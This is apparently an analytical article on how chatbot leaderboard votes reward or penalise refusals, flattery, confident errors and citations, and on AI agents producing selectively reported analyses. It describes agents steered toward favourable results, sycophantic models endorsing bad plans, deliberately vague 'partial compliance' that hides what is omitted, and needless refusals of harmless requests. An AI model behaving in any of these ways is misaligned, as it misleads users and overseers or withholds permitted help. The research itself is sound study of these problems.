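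Reviewers passed most of the reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 (86%). Human experts checked 40 of the reports, and a majority of the experts passed 31. These pass rates don't prove that the analyses were sound, since the human experts often disagreed with one another and the reviewers saw only a summary of each analysis, though readers of a published ranking usually see no more than that either.

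Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a similar experiment with 4,946 analyses, four AI models and three datasets. They fixed the estimand in advance and varied the instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and openly encouraged others to search for supporting results. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the dataset.

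An AI auditor with access to the full record of each run approved 3,303 of them. It rejected more than half of the runs in which agents were told to find support, and fewer than a quarter of the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The two experiments differ on how much an agent's belief alone affects its results. Bertran and colleagues found that telling agents the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, while Miao and colleagues found large differences from beliefs alone. This is probably because the agents in the Miao experiment had to try 100 models and choose one, which gave a belief many chances to influence the outcome. If so, the danger comes mainly from trying many analyses and reporting only one.

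Chatbot votes are well suited to this kind of search because some of the data are public, the regressions are quick, and companies have a strong interest in the result. A run in the experiment by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. The eight rankings from August 2024 would have been enough for a selective press release. OpenAI could have truthfully announced that GPT-4o-mini ranked ten places above Claude 3 Opus on hard prompts. Anthropic could have truthfully replied that Claude 3 Opus ranked four places higher on the same prompts once style was adjusted for. A fact-checker would have found no errors in either statement, because the problem lies in the analyses that each company left out.

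The same agents can help expose selective reporting because they can log everything they try. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, at a cost of about $100, and plotted the estimates as a specification curve. Seventy-one percent of the estimates were negative. The most influential choice was whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country or the number arriving. The range covering the middle 95% of the estimates was 2.8 times as wide as a typical analysis's own confidence interval, so an interval from any single analysis would have greatly understated the uncertainty.

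They also propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. It is twice the share of analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. Suppose a company reports a lead over a rival that is the largest of the 72 results on the relevant curve. The m-value is 2 × 1/72, or about 0.03, so the company either picked an unusually favorable analysis or happened upon one.

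Of the analyses that human researchers reported on immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random picks. Miao and colleagues take the excess, which was larger among statistically significant results, as a sign of selective reporting. That is plausible, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, and some of these may be unusual for that reason alone. The m-value also depends on which analyses are compared, so padding the set can distort it, just as it distorts a median.

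Bertran and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis include multiverse-style results and the exact prompts, along with the code and data. For rankings based on votes, the prompts matter because an agent told to "find out how our model compares" and one told to "find the analysis where our model does best" can produce the same published table. A full log of the specifications the agent ran would let readers tell the two apart.

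## Do users mark down safety refusals under every analysis?

Studies of Arena votes all find that models lose votes when they refuse requests, but the estimates of how many differ. A dataset from outside Arena seems to show no refusal penalty.

The most detailed evidence comes from *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), which started with 57,477 early Arena battles, the same dataset in which removing two votes changed the top-ranked model. Pasch kept only the 49,938 battles with a single user message, so that people were voting on the refusal itself rather than a later argument about it.

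### Five kinds of answer

Pasch separated ethical refusals, in which a model declines for legal, moral or safety reasons, from technical ones, in which it lacks the ability or the information (today's gold price, for example). A response that raises the same concerns but attempts the task counts as a disclaimer. A response that declines and then suggests an alternative counts as a refusal.

Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which put 88% of held-back answers in the right category. It then sorted all 99,876 answers:

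| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of battles against normal answers, and technical refusals won 13%. Ethical disclaimers won 27% of those battles but 38% overall, probably partly because they also faced weak opponents, including models that refused outright.

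Classifier errors are unlikely to explain the penalty. Refusals are so rare that if the classifier mislabeled just 1% of normal answers as ethical refusals, those answers would make up a third of the category. But they would win about 36% of the time, so the category's win rate would be at least 12% even if real ethical refusals never won, and the observed rate is only 8%.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on how the analyst scores ties. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals have a win rate of 28.5%, equivalent to trailing by 160 points on Arena's scale. If the analyst drops ties, the win rate falls to about 14% and the gap grows to about 320 points.

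### How much is due to length and wording?

Because refusals tend to be short, Pasch ran a regression that controlled for the length of both answers, their similarity to the prompt, the two models and the opponent's type of answer. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points, a technical refusal by 21.4 and a disclaimer by 7 to 10.

The 37.5-point drop cannot literally apply to a typical answer, since normal answers win only 36% of the time. Pasch used a linear regression, which can predict win rates below zero. The estimate is still good evidence that brevity is a minor part of the total penalty, because a refusal one standard deviation shorter than average would lose 7.9 points for its length, on top of the 37.5.

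Technical refusals also leave the user without an answer, yet the penalty for them is 16 points smaller. Pasch suggests that people feel judged when a model declines on ethical grounds. That may be true, but the prompts also differ. If one model refuses to write a rude limerick, the other may well write it, whereas probably neither model can give today's gold price.

Ethical refusals won somewhat more often when they were longer or more similar to the prompt. One standard deviation more length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, and one standard deviation more similarity with a win rate 1.6 points higher. Adding both to the 8% average gives about 19%, still around half the rate for normal answers.

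The 9 points describe an unusually long refusal, though. The standard error for the refusal's own length was about five times that for the opponent's length, which suggests that refusals vary far less in length than other answers do. For technical refusals, similarity was worth 2.5 points and length made no clear difference.

### Do voters accept refusals of dangerous requests?

Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags text about violence, hate, illegal activity and similar subjects. It flagged only 30% of them. The rest included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

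| Refused prompt | Refusals | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| Flagged for any reason | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Flagged for illegal activity | 443 | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| Flagged for hate | 41 | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| Flagged for violence | 234 | 5% | 57% | 38% |

Pasch concludes that voters are more tolerant when a refusal is clearly justified, but refusals of requests about illegal activity lost more than twice as often as they won. The 17% win rate for refusals of hate-related requests is based on only seven wins.

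Refusals may win more often on flagged prompts because the other model is also more likely to refuse a plainly dangerous request, rather than because voters tolerate refusals more. A voter who sees two refusals has no compliant answer to prefer, and these win rates do not take the opponent's answer into account. Suppose a refusal wins 4% of battles against a normal answer and 20% against another refusal, whatever the prompt. If the opponent refuses 19% of the unflagged prompts and 44% of the flagged ones, refusals will win 7% and 11% of battles, as in the table. The high tie rate for illegal activity fits this explanation. To test it, an analyst would have to compare flagged and unflagged prompts using only battles in which the other model complied.

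Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, also treat the penalty as dependent on competitors. They used LMArena data to fit a discrete choice model, a statistical model of how people choose among options. It covers both the user's decision to make a risky request and their choice between the two answers. Proprietary models gave better answers overall but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for risky requests. If all companies had to follow the same moderation policy, the open models could lose that advantage, and the market could become more concentrated.

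This agrees with Pasch on the direction of the effect, but it also means that the penalty for refusing depends on how rival models respond. An unchanged model's score can fall because a new rival complies with requests that every model used to refuse.

### What length adjustment and filters do to the penalty

If a model refuses 5% of prompts, wins 4% of those battles and loses the rest, and wins 50% of its other battles, its overall win rate is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 50% = 47.7%. That puts it 16 rating points behind an otherwise equal model that never refuses. Near the top of Arena's list in late November 2026, a 16-point drop would have moved a model down about ten places. A model that refused 10% of prompts would lose 32 points.

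Style adjustment has no variable for refusals, but it reduces this penalty by adjusting for length. If the refusal is 30 tokens long and the other answer 500, the difference divided by the sum is −0.89. With a standard deviation of 0.3, that is almost three standard deviations. At the length coefficient of 0.249 that LMSYS estimated, the regression predicts that an answer this short will win only 32% of the time against an equally strong model. The refusing model's estimated strength is then lowered only for the drop from 32% to 4%, rather than the full drop from 50%.

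The table shows the resulting loss in Arena points. In the last column, voters call a tie in 30% of the battles with a refusal, and each tie counts as half a win.

| Analysis | No ties | 30% ties |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 16 | 11 |
| Adjusted for length | 10 | 5 |
| Battles with refusals excluded | 0 | 0 |

A model can therefore lose anywhere from 0 to 16 points for the same behavior. Switching from the raw to the length-adjusted ranking raises this model's score by about six points relative to one that never refuses, and a reader could easily mistake the gain for evidence about the quality of its answers.

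The appropriate figure depends on the question. Length is a mediator here, because declining makes the answer short. Someone who wants to know how many votes a model loses by refusing should not control for length, but someone who wants to know whether voters dislike refusals more than other short answers should, as Pasch did.

Refusals can also distort the length coefficient. They are short but lose mainly for reasons other than length, so a regression without a refusal variable attributes some of their losses to length. This inflates the coefficient, and the length adjustment then raises the scores of all terse models too much, including those that never refuse.

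Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* lists an "Exclude Refusal" category, which drops every battle in which at least one model refused. Arena identifies refusals by simple keyword matching, with phrases such as "I can't assist".

Keyword matching is a crude way to identify refusals. Pasch used a broader list, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", to find likely refusals before labeling them by hand. The hand labels imply that at least 30% of the answers containing such phrases were not refusals. A narrower list wrongly flags fewer answers but misses refusals worded differently, so a model that declines in an unusual way would still be penalized for refusing when its rivals no longer were.

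Even a perfect refusal filter can overrate a model that refuses prompts it would answer badly. If the model in the example had answered everything and won 30% of the battles in which it now refuses, it would trail by 7 points. Excluding those battles removes the refusal penalty but also hides this weakness.

### Why another dataset shows no penalty

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report nearly identical refusal rates (around 72–73%) for the answers people chose and those they rejected, and conclude that refusing has little influence on preference.

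These judgments come from HH-RLHF rather than Arena. HH-RLHF is a set of about 169,000 pairs that Anthropic released for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. Raters comparing answers with harmlessness in mind may well judge a refusal differently from people who want their own request fulfilled.

The 72% is also suspiciously high, given that only about 6% of Arena answers in Pasch's data were refusals. Oprea and Bâra do not say how they detected refusals, but they may have searched whole conversations instead of final replies. In the examples they print, the chosen and rejected texts share every turn except the last. The average lengths they report, 956 and 940 characters, are more typical of a conversation than of a single reply. If a shared earlier turn contained "I can't do this" from the model, such a search would count a refusal on both sides, whichever final reply the rater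 preferred.

Even with accurate detection, equal rates could hide two opposite preferences. Suppose exactly one answer refuses in each of 1,000 pairs, half of them about harmful requests and half about ordinary ones. If raters choose the refusal 60% of the time for harmful requests and 40% for ordinary ones, they will choose 500 refusals and reject 500, so the overall rates will match.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues found signs of this in the same dataset. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, had an AI model describe each difference, and estimated how each one affected votes, holding word count equal. They left out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. The table includes PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 models about values.

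| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |

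HH-RLHF raters disliked evasive answers in general, but they preferred a refusal when the request was violent or illegal. An analyst who pools these requests with the rest may see no effect. Arena's 31-point figure is close to Pasch's 37.5, even though the two studies selected different prompts and detected refusals differently.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined what users wrote back to a model in chat logs, where they saw only one answer at a time. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers and were about equally common before positive and negative feedback. Some disappointed users may have left without replying. But in a battle, users also see the refusal next to an answer that may have complied, which probably makes the refusal look worse than it would alone.

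### An experiment with different ways of refusing

In votes from real use, the wording of a refusal varies with the request and the model. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated these factors in *Let Them Down Easy!* by assigning the answers. They gave 480 people in the United States a series of requests and asked them to imagine having a benign or malicious motive for each. For example, a participant might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book or to offend people. Each participant rated eight answers on seven-point scales, for 3,840 ratings in total.

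Participants rated five kinds of answer: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance (general information without the specific details that would make it usable) and full compliance. They liked full compliance best, whatever their assigned motive, and flat refusals least. Partial compliance lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, less than half as much as flat refusals did.

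The motive itself had almost no effect on the ratings. This seems to contradict Pasch's suggestion that voters tolerate justified refusals, but the two studies covered different requests. Zheng and colleagues used requests that looked innocent and screened every answer for harmful content, so a participant playing a malicious role who got full compliance received something like a list of ordinary jokes. The experiment shows that people playing a role still want an answer, but it offers little evidence of how they would react to real instructions for fraud. The researchers also could not confirm that participants stayed in their roles.

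Partial compliance can mislead users in a way that the ratings do not capture. The researchers define it as a response that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague and never states that anything is missing. A developer could use it to recover votes, but users might take an incomplete answer for a complete one. Openly refusing and giving reasons was more honest, though less popular with users.

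### AI judges are more lenient

Using an AI judge instead of human voters also changes the penalty for safety refusals. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that AI judges rated ethical refusals more favorably than Arena's users did. There was no such gap for technical refusals, so the result can't be explained by AI judges giving higher ratings to short or unhelpful answers in general. A cautious model can therefore rank higher with an AI judge than with human voters.

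AI judges can be lenient toward refusals and still misjudge which ones people prefer. Zheng and colleagues gave their five kinds of answer to six automated judges, five of them reward models. Among the ways of refusing, participants liked partial compliance most, but the judges often scored it lowest. Several judges scored flat refusals highest when the motive was malicious. On openly harmful requests, the judges disagreed with one another, and two reward models favored full compliance regardless of the motive. Switching from one AI judge to another may therefore change the sign of the refusal penalty as well as its size.

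### Does losing the vote mean the refusal was wrong?

A vote records whether the person who made the request liked the answer. If someone asks for a convincing email to steal a colleague's password, the colleague has the most to lose but does not get a vote. Refusing is the right answer, even though the refusal will probably lose the battle.

Arena's voters sometimes prefer content that a safety policy would exclude. *EvalTree* (2025) looked at battles in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only one of the two answers as toxic. The other was often a refusal. The flagged answer won 50.9% of these battles and the unflagged answer won 28.0%; the rest were ties. The unflagged answers did much better than the ethical refusals in Pasch's study, probably because many unflagged answers gave the user harmless help.

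These preferences matter if developers train on the votes. Movva and colleagues relabeled the Arena examples where voters had favored harmful answers over refusals. This improved safety by 37% on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, without lowering overall performance. The relabeling replaces the voters' judgment with the researchers' view of what is harmful, so it is a value judgment as well as data cleaning.

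The lost votes also don't show that the refusals were right. Most refusals in Pasch's data were responses to prompts that the moderation tool had not flagged. Refusing to help someone cheat in a single-player video game, for example, protects nobody. The tool misses some harmful requests, so an analyst would need people to judge, without seeing the votes, whether a model should have answered each prompt. The analyst could then report the penalty for justified refusals separately from the penalty for needless refusals, which developers have good reason to reduce.

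## Do people prefer flattering or confidently wrong answers once style is held constant?

People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, even after adjustment for length. Readers also often miss mistakes in fluent or well-referenced answers, but this doesn't mean they like wrong answers. Informing voters better would therefore help them catch more errors, but they might enjoy flattery as much as before.

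### Flattery with and without length control

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which:

- an off-the-shelf Llama model
- the same model trained further on everybody's PRISM ratings
- a version that also learned from that person's own ratings
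- a Llama model that received a written description of the person

Participants typed an opening prompt, saw all four answers side by side and picked a favorite. They then chatted with the models for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. They did this four times, once each on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing.

An AI grader, GPT-5.4, scored the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on sycophancy, relationship-seeking, specificity and opinionatedness. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting like a friend rather than a tool. The grader gave nearly the same scores when it repeated the task, but that doesn't show that people would call the same answers sycophantic.

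Kirk and colleagues entered all four traits into one regression, then added answer length. In the table, the figures for first choice and top rank are odds ratios, so 1.10 means one more point on the trait scale went with 10% higher odds. The rating figures are points out of 100.

| Trait | First choice | With length | Ranked best | With length | Rating | With length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
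| Sycophancy | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 2.73 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | 1.17 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.12 | 1.44 | 1.11 |
| Specificity | 1.57 | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.33 | 5.68 | 4.88 |
| Opinionatedness | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

After adjusting for length, the association between sycophancy and preference is weaker but persists on all three measures. In log-odds, it falls by about a third for first choices and almost two fifths for top ranks. Relationship-seeking loses more than half of its association with both, and its association with first choices is no longer statistically significant. By contrast, the association between opinionatedness and top ranks becomes significant only after the adjustment.

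For top ranks, one extra point of sycophancy is worth about 47 points on the Arena scale before the length adjustment and 29 after it. Training on preferences raised sycophancy by only half a point on average, which would be worth about 14 Arena points after the adjustment, or 1.1 points on the 100-point rating. The same training made answers more specific, which by the same arithmetic would be worth 2.2 rating points, about twice as much as the added sycophancy.

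The first choice is the cleanest of the three measures, because participants made it before they could influence the models. Later in a conversation, agreeable users drew more sycophantic replies, so a participant who already liked a model may have led it to flatter them more. The first choice also has the weakest link with sycophancy, at about 17 Arena points per scale point after the length adjustment. This may be partly because opening answers had little to agree with. The grader gave 45% of them the lowest possible sycophancy score, compared with 17% of whole conversations.

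These regressions adjusted for length but not for formatting, correctness or which model wrote the answer. If the better models flattered more, flattery would look more popular than it is.

Adjusting for length is also awkward here because praise adds words. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, AI judges tended to give longer answers higher sycophancy scores. The correlation between length and sycophancy was 0.55 for prompts that put the model under pressure from an authority. It was −0.16 for prompts that invited praise of the user's ego, because the most sycophantic answers to those were short and gushing. Adjusting for length could therefore understate the reward for flattery on the first kind of prompt and overstate it on the second.

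### Experiments that control the flattery

Kirk and colleagues could only observe how sycophantic each answer was, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied it experimentally in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one experiment, they also varied tone separately. They asked 804 people to imagine being the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticized the poster's behavior, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

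Participants rated the endorsing replies 0.64 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale. Warmth had no detectable effect on the quality ratings, alone or in combination with endorsement. These ratings are the most direct evidence that people prefer agreement when tone is held constant.

Two further experiments gave similar results. One varied whether participants believed that a human or an AI had written the reply. In the other, participants used a live chat to discuss a conflict from their own lives.

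| Experiment | People | Quality rating | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +0.64 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, stated author varied | 801 | +0.90 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +25% | −10% |

The replies that people rated more highly also left them surer of themselves and less willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues registered their main regressions in advance. The results held when the researchers adjusted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, and when they used a model that does not assume equal steps between points on the rating scale.

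The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. So participants may have been avoiding criticism rather than seeking flattery.

There is some support for that reading in a study by Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The versions differed only in their instructions. In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version toward a wrong answer:

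| Version | Correct after pushback |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Told to be mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Told to be strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect than the other three, and 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. Ratings of the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones did not differ significantly. Extra flattery apparently did not raise ratings, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on benchmark tests. But with about 50 people per version, the study could have been too small to detect a modest difference.

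The participants were discussing matters of opinion, and the accuracy figures come from other questions, so they were not knowingly choosing errors over truth. Naveed and Fain also note that their instructions changed both warmth and agreement, so they cannot say whether people missed the warmth or the agreement in the accuracy-first version.

When people try several chatbots and choose between them, many still pick the flattering one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that asking people which AI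 was most useful might produce a different ranking from asking which they preferred.

The evidence that people prefer warmth without agreement is weaker. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes a 2025 study by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky in which readers preferred less human-like text in many settings. Arena's voters did favor positive tone in the regression by Chen and colleagues, but that regression didn't include agreement as a variable. If answers that agree with the user also tend to sound cheerful, some of the apparent preference for positive tone may be a preference for agreement.

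### Agreement is sometimes correct

If a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a chatbot should agree. A regression that measures agreement without checking whether the user is right will count a vote for that answer as a vote for sycophancy.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described each pair of answers in part of the HH-RLHF data with 23 features and found that an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's beliefs, with the other features held equal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also analyzed HH-RLHF, along with Chatbot Arena and a third dataset, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were still somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the effect differed between datasets, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

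Preference data therefore reward agreement, but only part of that reward is for sycophancy. The reward for agreeing with a false claim or a bad plan is the part that should worry a safety evaluator, and an average over all prompts can hide it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had to choose between user approval and expert doubts when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training rewards. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

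Before the launch, the company had three kinds of evidence:

- Its standard tests of the model's behavior generally looked good.
- It had given the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and they seemed to like it.
- Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

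None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It trusted the users' response and launched the update.

The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. Over the weekend OpenAI saw that the model was flattering people, validating doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

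OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call", but its account does not suggest that the A/B test measured users' reactions incorrectly. Testing more users would have shown more precisely whether people liked the model, but not whether it was good for them, which the company also needed to know. Style adjustment might even have made matters worse, because the testers had complained about tone, and a sentiment-adjusted ranking removes the effect of tone.

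The account gives no figures for the A/B test, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly users preferred the update or on which requests. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block its launch even when A/B tests look good.

### Do people notice errors in polished answers?

Researchers tested this early on with machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws. The judges, who included crowd workers, experts and AI models, rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. When the researchers asked for separate scores on accuracy and other qualities, the AI judges evaluated accuracy much better, but the crowd workers did not improve significantly. The crowd workers probably missed the errors, because a separate accuracy score should have helped if they had noticed them and merely cared more about other things.

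Confident wording makes errors harder to spot. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported in 2023 that raters found fewer factual errors in assertive answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also found that evaluators recognized fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured the effect of hedging by having 210 people, about 42 in each condition, rate from 0 to 100 how likely an AI partner's placements on a board were to be correct. The table shows the average rating and how much higher people rated correct placements than wrong ones.

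| Condition | Average rating | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generic messages | 77.6 | −0.1 |
| Descriptions | 67.3 | 16.8 |
| Hedged messages | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| Board visible | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| Self-hedged messages | 61.5 | 8.8 |

Hedged messages helped people tell when the AI was right about as much as seeing the board did. They also lowered people's overall trust that the AI was correct, so a careful model could lose votes. The self-hedged condition, which the researchers consider the one a developer could deploy, helped much less. Hedging is useful only if the model expresses doubt where it is more likely to be wrong.

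Warmth may have a similar effect on people's judgment. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed more with a warm chatbot whether its answer was correct or wrong, but the increase was statistically significant only for wrong answers. This does not establish that warmth increased agreement more for wrong answers than for correct ones. Only seven participants mentioned warmth in their comments, so if it influenced the others, few were aware of it.

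These experiments mostly measured belief or agreement rather than which answer people would vote for, and there is less evidence on votes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 conversations, most of them about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something.

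Two cases are too few to show that voters prefer errors, but they suggest why a leaderboard may be a poor measure of accuracy. Many prompts involve no facts that voters could check, and on the rest the outcome depends on what the voter already knows.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Links to sources should make an answer easier to check, but they can also give the impression that someone has already checked it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web. Voters favored answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209). For about 800 conversations, the researchers then had an AI model compare each claim with the web page cited for it.

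Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. The coefficient was 0.285 for claims with a supporting citation and 0.273 for claims with an irrelevant one, or about 50 and 47 points per standard deviation on the Arena scale. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Longer answers tend to contain more claims of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect length or thoroughness. The "irrelevant" label also covers milder faults, such as a source on a related topic or an inference that goes slightly beyond the cited page. The finding supports the view that voters seldom open the links, but it does not show that they would still favor a badly sourced answer after opening them.

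Scientists appear to be more careful. *SciArena* (2025), which covers a similar platform for questions about research papers, found that users preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attached to the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 of that platform's comparisons, made by 102 researchers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while an answer with a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a second, much smaller dataset, experts penalized answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

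The estimated effect of length on the scientists' votes also depends on how the regression is specified. *SciArena* reported a length coefficient of 0.141, or about 24 Arena points in favor of longer answers. Hou and colleagues added variables for citations and for content that the other answer lacked, and let the effects vary by model, subject and type of question. In their regression, greater length lowered the chance of winning by 1.2 percentage points, which they could not distinguish from zero. The apparent preference for longer answers may therefore have been a preference for their content. Nobody has published comparable alternative regressions for the irrelevant citations in Search Arena.

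### Would adjusting for tone hide sycophancy?

For someone studying whether flattery or false confidence wins votes, the advantage of a cheerful manner is part of the result.

Arena's sentiment adjustment is also a poor measure of sycophancy, because its classifier doesn't use the user's messages and so can't detect whether an answer agrees with them. Suppose a user plans to stop taking prescribed tablets after feeling better for a week. The answer "That sounds like a reasonable decision" endorses a dangerous plan, but the classifier would probably label it neutral because its tone is calm. "I'm so glad you're feeling better! Please ask your doctor before you stop" is cheerful but not sycophantic. The adjustment would discount votes for the second answer but not for the first.

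When flattery is gushing, style adjustment removes some of its reward, and a safety evaluator who looks only at the adjusted ranking will miss that part. The raw ranking includes the reward but doesn't show how much of a model's score comes from it. The evaluator needs a separate variable for agreement with wrong claims or plans, and should report its coefficient with and without controls for length and tone. If the coefficient shrinks when tone is added, that may only mean that flattery appeals to people partly through its tone.

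An experiment would separate the two more reliably. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote instructions for making an existing answer more agreeable without overdoing it, and for then removing the agreeable language. Researchers could apply these to both correct and incorrect answers, vary warmth separately, and let ordinary Arena visitors vote on the results. They could then estimate how many votes an error loses a flattering answer and how many it loses one that doesn't flatter.

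Even an unadjusted leaderboard could easily miss a serious change. Suppose a fifth of prompts ask for personal advice, and an update makes a model endorse bad plans in half of those conversations, or a tenth of all conversations. If the model wins 60% of the battles in which it endorses a bad plan and 50% of the rest, its overall win rate rises to 51%. That is a gain of 7 Arena points, which is within the ±10 margin of a newly listed model.
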